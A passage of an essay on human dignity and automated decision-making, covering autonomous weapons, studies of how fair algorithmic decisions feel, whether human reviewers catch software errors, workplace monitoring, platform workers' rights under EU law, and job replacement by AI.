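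Heyns's defenders can answer that somebody decided to drop the bomb and could have called off the attack on learning that a family was there. But nobody decides to kill the particular person who steps on a landmine. If the dignity argument is sound, landmines also violate dignity, though armies have used them for generations. The treaty that bans anti-personnel mines was motivated more by the civilians they kill and maim than by any theory about machines.

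Sharkey's objections also have a weakness, because engineers might overcome some of them. If a weapon learned to identify civilians better than any soldier, that part of her case would fail, but Heyns's would remain. Engineering is less likely to remove the need for someone to answer for a death. Huq, though sceptical about human decisions elsewhere, would exclude machines from morally charged judgements. He also thinks there might be a duty to keep a human involved in drone strikes if that reduced their number without seriously harming the war effort.

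The AI Act doesn't cover military weapons, so none of its bans applies here. The dignity argument is probably strongest outside war. Soldiers may generally attack enemy soldiers without giving them a hearing, unless those enemies have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Police officers may normally kill someone only when nothing less will protect life. When a man with a knife is shouting in a stairwell, an officer has to consider whether talking to him might work. If a police force sent an armed robot to decide alone whether to kill him, the force would deny him a hearing while one could still help him.

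## Whether human review protects the people being judged

Human review gives the person being judged somebody to talk to, but the reviewer may not listen and may make a harmful mistake. A police officer sent to confront a man with a knife, for example, may shoot him when talking would have worked. Legislators who require human review usually assume that people mind being judged by software, and that a human reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

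### Disliking the machine or disliking the result

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a small British city about fictional automated decisions, such as refusing someone a loan or a promotion. The title comes from a participant who objected that the software ignored a man's "actual ability, success or whatever". Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". But some participants accepted the decisions. One approved of refusing a loan to a man with a low income because the explanation told the man how much more he would have to earn to get one.

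Every case in the study ended badly for the person concerned, and nobody saw a human make the same decision, so the interviews can't show whether people disliked the software or the bad news. Two online experiments, with 325 and 65 people, compared ways of explaining the decisions. How fair people found a decision depended on the type of explanation mainly when they could compare several types side by side.

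Two later studies varied the decision-maker and the result separately. For *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), Newman, Fast and Harmon asked 199 working adults about a company that promoted or laid off half its staff. Participants rated the process's fairness on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.92 when managers chose the staff and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They rated promotions as fairer than layoffs, but the gap between managers and algorithm was similar for both, so bad news alone doesn't explain it. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership.

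The gap was much smaller when Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 employees of a large private university about a new way of deciding raises and layoffs. They rated the process 3.35 for fairness when an algorithm made the decisions and 3.52 when a human team did. The kind of information used made slightly more difference. A process based on measures such as hours worked scored 3.30, while one based on qualities such as attitude towards others scored 3.58. The employees seem to have minded being reduced to numbers at least as much as being judged by an algorithm.

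In *Medical AI and human dignity* (2022), Formosa, Rogers and colleagues asked 478 North Americans to imagine that a health professional or an AI app was deciding about their care, and collected 1,191 responses. One question was whether the decision-maker treated them "as if I were an object", which is close to the German court's object formula. These were the average ratings, from 1 to 5, for decisions about a scarce kidney or ventilator.

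| | Human grants it | AI grants it | Human refuses it | AI refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How dehumanizing the treatment felt | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| How respectful the treatment felt | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |

In imagined scenarios, people found it slightly more dehumanizing to receive a kidney from software than to be refused one by a human, yet they rated the software as more respectful. For diagnoses, the decision-maker mattered more. A human who found nothing wrong scored 3.55 for respect, and software that identified the illness scored 3.39. Perhaps people with unexplained symptoms want somebody's attention, while people on a waiting list mostly want the organ. Someone who really needed a kidney, rather than imagining it, might care even less about whether a human or software allocated it.

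### When people prefer the machine

People accept some automated decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, reports that people judge humans and algorithms about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but see algorithms as less fair at hiring and evaluating workers. Some also trust software to allocate scarce resources impartially. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, a survey of about 170 people, 69% found this use of AI acceptable and 82% thought AI was likely to be less biased than humans. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024), people likewise thought computer programs were better than hospital staff at avoiding bias and error, though they credited the staff with feelings and a will of their own.

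*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment at a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI. Among applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a recruiter. They were also less likely to report gender discrimination (3.30% compared with 5.98%). However, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

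This is good evidence that many people will talk to a machine, but it doesn't show that they would accept its decision, because human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and the applicants knew this. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) adds that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI judge, using 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. They asked most of the applicants to record answers to set questions, and told some that AI would evaluate the recording and others that the hiring team would. The share who completed the interview was about three percentage points lower when AI was the evaluator, a difference that could easily be chance. Recording had a much larger effect. Only 40% completed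 a recorded interview, compared with 68% of those invited to a live video call with a human interviewer, although just 94 people were invited to the live call.

Applicants may therefore care more about whether anybody responds to them than about whether software scores them. That would explain why so many people in the Philippines were content with an AI that responded to them. The two experiments took place in different countries and industries, so this is only a hypothesis. In a separate survey, Avery and colleagues also found that people expected more competition when a company used recorded interviews, which has nothing to do with dignity. If the hypothesis is right, a bank could make refused applicants feel much less insulted by giving them software that asks about their missed payments and takes the answers into account.

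Whether it would also remove the wrong depends on one's view of dignity. On the welfare view, people's feelings about a decision are part of what matters, so these studies are directly relevant. On the free-choice view, the 78% and the 5% are both reasons to let people choose. If dignity is an end in itself, software can wrong people who don't mind, like the tenant who has grown used to refusals. People can also feel humiliated when nobody has wronged them, as Killmister's racist patient does. No survey can settle whether either of them has a valid complaint. But surveys are relevant to the argument that refusing somebody without a hearing is an insult because people take it as one. The Philippine results suggest that this custom may already be changing.

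### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 stressed the discretion of the official using it, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could perform the oversight these policies require.

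One reason human review can fail to protect people is that reviewers defer to the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. They look less carefully once software has given an answer, and may follow it even when other evidence contradicts it. Green cites a study in which London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The more experienced radiologists were misled less often, but they also made many more mistakes than usual.

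People also overrule software when it is right. American judges often depart from a defendant's risk score, and according to Green they frequently detain people whom the software recommended releasing. Several studies found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better and overrode many of their software's errors.

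*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary from person to person), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

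The average combines gains and losses. When the human was better than the AI, the two together outperformed the human alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the human lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. People identifying birds from photographs were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. They suspect that people who are worse at a task than the software are also worse at knowing when to trust it.

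### What changes as models improve

As software improves, human review can start to add more errors than it removes, because the reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to overturn wrongly. Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims with software that gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. She fixes 30 errors and adds 18, which leaves 88. If the office buys better software that gets only 40 claims wrong, and she reviews at the same rates, she fixes 12 errors and adds about 19. That leaves about 47, more than the 40 there would have been without her review. These figures are invented, but any reviewer who sometimes overturns correct decisions will eventually add more errors than she removes if the software keeps improving and she doesn't.

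She could respond by overturning fewer decisions, but she would probably also pay less attention. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with an AI that the researchers had deliberately made imperfect.

Research on chatbots and similar systems has found much the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), published in October 2026 as a successor to the 2024 analysis by the same team, used AI agents to find studies and extract their results. It covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 of a standard deviation, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The estimate of that loss comes from a small part of the evidence, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. The loss is larger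 than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't prove that human involvement has become more harmful. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably includes little evidence on the newest models.

The new analysis also found, more hopefully, that the combination did better when humans and AI divided the work than when both did the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments, but the result is plausible. In the hotel experiment, people read the same review as the software and could add only their own opinion. A loan officer can phone the applicant and learn about her hospital stay. People's worse performance at spotting fake reviews doesn't prove that they are bad at finding information the software lacks.

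### Reviewing every case or hearing appeals

Phoning every applicant would cancel most of the savings from automation, so an organization with many cases has to choose between reviewing every case briefly and giving a proper hearing to applicants who ask for one.

An appeal has two advantages over routine review. It usually brings new information, because the person explains what went wrong, and in many systems it can't make the outcome worse for them. A routine reviewer can turn an approval into a refusal, as judges do when they detain people the software would have released. Green objects that appeals leave it to people already harmed by a decision to challenge it. He also doubts that reviewers who handle appeals would judge the software any better than other reviewers do.

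Figures from American health insurance suggest that review helps many people who appeal but may leave many wrong refusals in place. Private insurers that run plans under Medicare, the public programme for older people, decide whether to approve some treatments before paying for them. KFF, a health research organization, reported that in 2023 they fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12% of the refusals, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore fully or partly reversed roughly 300,000 refusals, but about 2.8 million were never appealed. If even a quarter of those would have been overturned on appeal, about 700,000 wrong refusals were left in place.

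These figures don't show how many of the refusals came from software. The insurers also weren't necessarily wrong in 82% of all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some probably won by sending in a missing document. But the figures do show that a right of appeal can work very well for those who use it without helping most of the people it covers.

In Michigan, the right to appeal helped even less. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used a system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. Many notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking, so they missed the deadline to respond. The state later re-examined 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. Those reviewers already knew that the system was in trouble and were looking for mistakes. A clerk who approves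 software's decisions all day has no such reason to look for them.

An organization can hear everyone who appeals and also have independent staff investigate a random sample of the cases in which nobody complained. The sample would show whether people who don't complain are mostly content or mostly unaware. Checking individual files still misses some problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies in a public employment service's partly automated system. The groups fared equally overall, but the total hid differences by age and salary that no reviewer could have seen by reading one candidate's file.

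Green therefore wants institutions to take on more of the oversight. Before a public agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that any human review it proposed would work, and win approval through a democratic process. These requirements would have been a serious obstacle to a system like MiDAS. But the process is slow, and officials may become good at writing justifications. It also wouldn't give the woman who was refused a bank loan anyone to talk to, so it can supplement her right to a hearing but not replace it.

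### Reviewers who only sign

Many people want a human to check the software even if the software is better. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, a survey of 146 parents and carers, 66% said they would still want a doctor or nurse to check their child's scans if AI were better at reading them. If reviewing scans were like spotting fake hotel reviews, the check would make the readings somewhat less accurate. The parents may not have believed that AI could be better, or may have wanted something other than accuracy. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* may help explain their answer. In that study, 596 people in Singapore compared different ways of using medical AI. Who was responsible for the decision influenced their choices most, followed by whether the AI could explain itself. They preferred doctors to keep responsibility for treatment.

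A reviewer who signs whatever the software recommends doesn't make decisions more accurate or take real responsibility for them. The bank may still use her signature to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. People don't seem to find token involvement very reassuring. Newman and colleagues asked 189 people about how a company set its staff's bonuses. Participants saw algorithm-led processes as less fair than human-led ones, even though in one algorithmic version the human resources team could adjust each bonus by up to 10%. But the main comparison grouped that version with the fully automatic one, so letting staff make small adjustments may have made the process seem slightly fairer.

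A defender of dignity would also object to judging reviews only by their accuracy, because being heard matters even when the decision doesn't change. A study of error rates would show no benefit from the hour an employee spent hearing out the refused applicant if the employee still couldn't lend to her. If the software had noticed her hospital stay and approved the loan, the result would count as a success, although nobody had heard her. But the applicant might well prefer getting the loan to being heard.

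Rubber-stamp review can also wrong the reviewer. Green warns that agencies and software companies can use human oversight to shift blame for an algorithm's mistakes onto low-ranking employees. If a family loses its home because of a wrong ranking, the housing clerk's manager can truthfully say that a human being approved the list, even though the clerk had only twelve seconds for each name and no real chance of catching the mistake. If the office keeps her in the job mainly to have somebody to blame, it treats her, too, merely as a means.

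## What follows for monitoring and replacing workers

If the housing clerk thinks the office keeps her only to take the blame, she can resign, but she needs her wages to pay the rent. All employers use their employees, as diners use waiters, and Kant didn't object to this as long as both sides agree. Leo XIII doubted that agreement was enough, and wrote in *Rerum Novarum* (1891) that a worker who accepts harsh conditions "through necessity or fear of a worse evil" is a victim of force and injustice.

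None of the three views deals easily with this pressure. A defender of free choice must either accept that it invalidates consent, and so doubt most employment contracts, or concede that an employee who accepts a camera in her home office has no complaint. Kleingeld's test requires consent to the particular use, but many people signed their contracts before their employer's software existed. On the welfare view, taking a job shows that someone prefers it to her alternatives, which is weak evidence that any one of its conditions is good for her.

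EU data protection authorities assume that employees can rarely consent freely to the use of their data, so employers usually need another legal ground. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* questions whether laws designed around consumers could ever have protected workers well. A shopper who dislikes a website's tracking can go elsewhere in seconds, but changing jobs may take months. Algorithmic management influenced the work of 42.3% of EU workers in a 2024 survey, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

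### Monitoring

In December 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined a property company €40,000, partly over software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and counted people as inactive if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company could dock their pay for inactive time that they didn't explain or make up. The CNIL pointed out that "inactive" employees might have been on the phone or in a meeting. In April 2025 Italy's authority fined the region of Lombardy €50,000, partly for how it kept records of its employees' web browsing.

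Better software could recognize phone calls, which would resolve the French employees' complaint about accuracy, but they could still object to being watched all day. The German judges argued in the census case that people behave differently when they don't know what others are recording. An employer pays for an employee's work, but she still has purposes of her own during working hours, and she may not look up her symptoms or write to a union if she expects her manager to see her screen.

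Much of this monitoring may also be wrong on the welfare view. In 2022 Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined studies of electronic monitoring covering more than 23,000 people. They found that it slightly increased stress, with no sign that it improved performance on average. But some monitoring helps people. A device that records lorry drivers' hours can stop employers from making them drive while exhausted, so a ban on all monitoring would be a mistake on any of the three views.

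### Hiring, scheduling and dismissal

Derek Mobley says that employers using software from the company Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim, which Workday denies. His position is like that of the woman whose loan application the bank refused, except that applying elsewhere may not help him because many employers use the same supplier.

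Software that allocates shifts can also punish people without anyone intending it. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A manager would have known that striking is different from oversleeping, though a hostile one might have punished the strikers more.

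The largest case about dismissal concerns Uber, which the Dutch data protection authority fined €824,990,000 in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute decisions.

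The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, so they waited six years for a ruling, and the fine doesn't go to them. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite the organization's survey of platform workers in Texas, which found similar problems. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Getting an account back doesn't replace the income a driver lost while locked out. In the organization's wider research, drivers also said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings.

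### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 to protect the roughly 43 million people there who find work through apps. If a platform controls how they work, the law presumes they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

Several of the directive's rules on software also protect people who really are self-employed. Platforms must tell them how automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, read their private conversations, collect data when they aren't working or offering to work, or try to predict whether they will join a union. These bans apply even if a worker agrees, which makes sense if she may be agreeing only because she needs the money.

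Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which in some cases lets software decide first and a person review the decision afterwards. The worker can also demand an explanation and a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The European Transport Workers' Federation expects an end to "robofiring" (ETF's *Platform Directive win platform workers and their unions*). That will depend on whether the people who decide have time to look at each case, since a manager could approve dismissals recommended by software without examining them.

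A directive normally takes effect through national laws, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass the laws for this one. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries without a draft law, including Germany, whose upper house of parliament had asked for one in September.

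Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws when they carry out the directive. That may be worse for workers than the delay. Until the late countries act, riders there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers.

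The directive also leaves out most of the 42.3%. A warehouse that uses software to time its permanent staff isn't a platform, so it has to follow the GDPR and national labour law but not these bans. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the German government doesn't currently plan to extend the rules beyond platform work.

### Getting the evidence

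Drivers have often had to use data protection law to find out how companies use software to manage them. Six Uber drivers asked the company for their personal data and for information about how it matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, made similar requests. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered both companies to disclose specified data and explain some of their automated decisions.

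*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study of whether such drivers would still win under the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec carried it out for the European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to Europe's unions. They applied the proposals to four past workplace cases and concluded that employers would have more grounds for refusing requests for data. For example, a platform could argue that a driver was misusing the right of access because he wanted evidence for an employment dispute. At present, his reason doesn't normally matter. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German patient could demand a copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist.

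In another of the four cases, drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for suspected fraud. Three of the four drivers won because Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would make it easier for Uber to argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contract with the drivers.

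The study is a legal prediction from an institute that favours workers, and courts might interpret the changes more narrowly than it predicts. A driver could truthfully say that he wants to check whether Uber's records are accurate, which is a data protection purpose, and then use them in court. National governments have also resisted the change to the rules on automated decisions, so that part may never become law. Employers also have a reasonable complaint, because a dismissed manager can demand years of emails mainly to get a larger settlement.

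But a worker who doesn't know why software dismissed her can hardly contest the decision, so weakening the right of access weakens most of her other rights. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond* recommends strengthening collective enforcement instead, so that unions could more easily bring complaints for their members. That would help a driver who can't afford a lawyer or fears losing his account if he complains.

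### Recording people's work

In November 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* described workers at Objectways, a data company in southern India, who folded towels again and again with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The company's customers use such recordings to teach robots the movements.

These workers at least know they are making recordings, which is their job. On Kleingeld's test, the company doesn't use them merely as a means if it would, on principle, leave out anyone who refused. It would be different if a hotel filmed its laundry staff for "quality control" and sold the film to a robotics company. The staff would have agreed to fold towels and perhaps to be checked, but not to train a robot. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule is meant for cases like this.

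Consent still doesn't protect the people who may lose most. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help teach its AI to build financial models. The bankers were free to refuse, but if the software succeeds, it will hurt graduates who had hoped for junior jobs in banks and were never asked. Like the writer who sells his family's medical history, the bankers are selling something that affects other people.

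A union can bargain for some of those people. American video game performers, who provide voices and movements for games, approved a new contract in July 2025 after a long strike. It requires studios to get performers' consent for digital replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so that studios can't replace them with the replicas. But the contract can't do much for young actors who never get a first role.

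### Whether losing a job can violate dignity

Replacing someone with a machine is almost the opposite of using her merely as a means, because the employer stops using her. A translator whose publisher replaces her with equally good software has no grounds for complaint under Kant's distinction between price and dignity. If replacement were always wrong, it would also be hard to explain why a baker may put a neighbour out of business by opening a better shop across the street.

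How a publisher replaces a translator with software can still wrong her. The publisher might have trained the software on her drafts while promising that her job was safe, or dismissed her by automated email after twenty years. Her complaint would then be about deceit or contempt, and she would have the same complaint if another translator had replaced her.

The American union federation goes further by claiming that work is essential to dignity, which would make even a considerate replacement a loss of dignity. Catholic teaching gives this claim some support. In 1981 Pope John Paul II wrote that people realize themselves through work, and that work is for people rather than people for work. Leo XIV said he chose his name partly because AI brings new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". *Magnifica Humanitas* continues this tradition. Its principle that people affected by AI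 should share in decisions about it would give the translator a say before the publisher buys the software.

But the encyclical's warning against measuring people's worth by efficiency also weakens the unions' claim. If the translator's worth never depended on her output, a machine that outperforms her can't reduce it. Pensioners and people too ill to work have full dignity. The claim is more plausible if dignity means being treated as an equal by others, as it does for Barclay, because many societies look down on adults without jobs.

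Some evidence supports this version. In 2014 the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one anymore. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from other people's expectations. A society could change those expectations, though probably not in time to help the translator.

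### Working together, or being paid to stop

Modi hopes few people will face this problem. In the speech on PMIndia, he predicted an era when humans and intelligent systems "co-create, co-work, and co-evolve", and compared AI to the early internet, which created jobs nobody had foreseen. He also said the future of work depends on what people decide, and called for retraining as a "mass movement".

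The comparison may be right, but no particular worker can rely on it. Retraining also helps her less if AI can do the new job before she has learned it. People and AI will keep working together only while the person adds something, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that the two together often did worse than the better of them alone. When AI alone does better than the pair, an employer has a financial reason to replace the worker.

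On the welfare view, an employer could compensate workers instead of keeping them in their jobs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a publisher employs ten translators at €40,000 a year each and replaces them with software that costs €50,000 a year. It saves €350,000 a year, or €1.75 million over five years. Each translator is out of work for a year and then finds a job that pays €25,000, so together they lose €1 million over those five years. The publisher could compensate them fully and still be €750,000 better off, and readers might also get cheaper books.

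If the publisher pays the translators nothing, the total gain is the same, but the translators bear the whole loss. Utilitarians have a reason to support taxing some of the gain and paying it to the translators, because €15,000 a year usually matters more to someone earning €25,000 than to a company's shareholders. Utilitarians should also count losses other than income. Studies since the 1990s have repeatedly found that unemployment lowers people's satisfaction by much more than the lost pay explains. If these other losses were worth more than €75,000 to each translator over the five years, the replacement would do more harm than good.

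### The rules each view supports

| Rule | Dignity view | Welfare view | Free-choice view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting workers before introducing a system | Required, because it affects how their employer treats them | Worthwhile if it prevents enough mistakes and stress | A matter for contracts and voluntary unions |
| Limits on monitoring | Firm bans on the most intrusive kinds, even if workers agree | Limits where the harm exceeds the benefit | Full disclosure, with workers free to accept |
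| A share in the gains | Enough that nobody depends on an employer's mercy | Strong support, through taxes and income support | Whatever workers can negotiate |
| Slower automation | Time for notice and a hearing | Only if faster change would do more harm | Opposed, unless the parties agree to it |

Consulting workers has the broadest support, and the Platform Work Directive requires it. It is also fairly cheap. Riders could have told Deliveroo that its system penalized illness long before a court did. But consultation does not give workers a veto, so an employer can consider their views carefully and still replace them all.

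The views differ most on whether to slow automation. A delay gives the translators time to retrain, but it makes readers wait for cheaper books, and in medicine it could make patients wait for treatment. A defender of dignity can justify a notice period, since people need time to change their plans. It is harder to justify keeping someone for years in a job that a machine does better, because her employer would be paying her for work that nobody needs, and she might find that more humiliating than losing the job.

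The case for slowing down is stronger if AI replaces people in most occupations at once. The translator couldn't then move to another kind of work, and workers could no longer bargain by refusing to work. Income support would pay her rent, but she would depend on a government that no longer needed her labour or the taxes on her wages. A defender of dignity might therefore want her to have a legal right to that income, or to own a share of the machines, before her job disappears.
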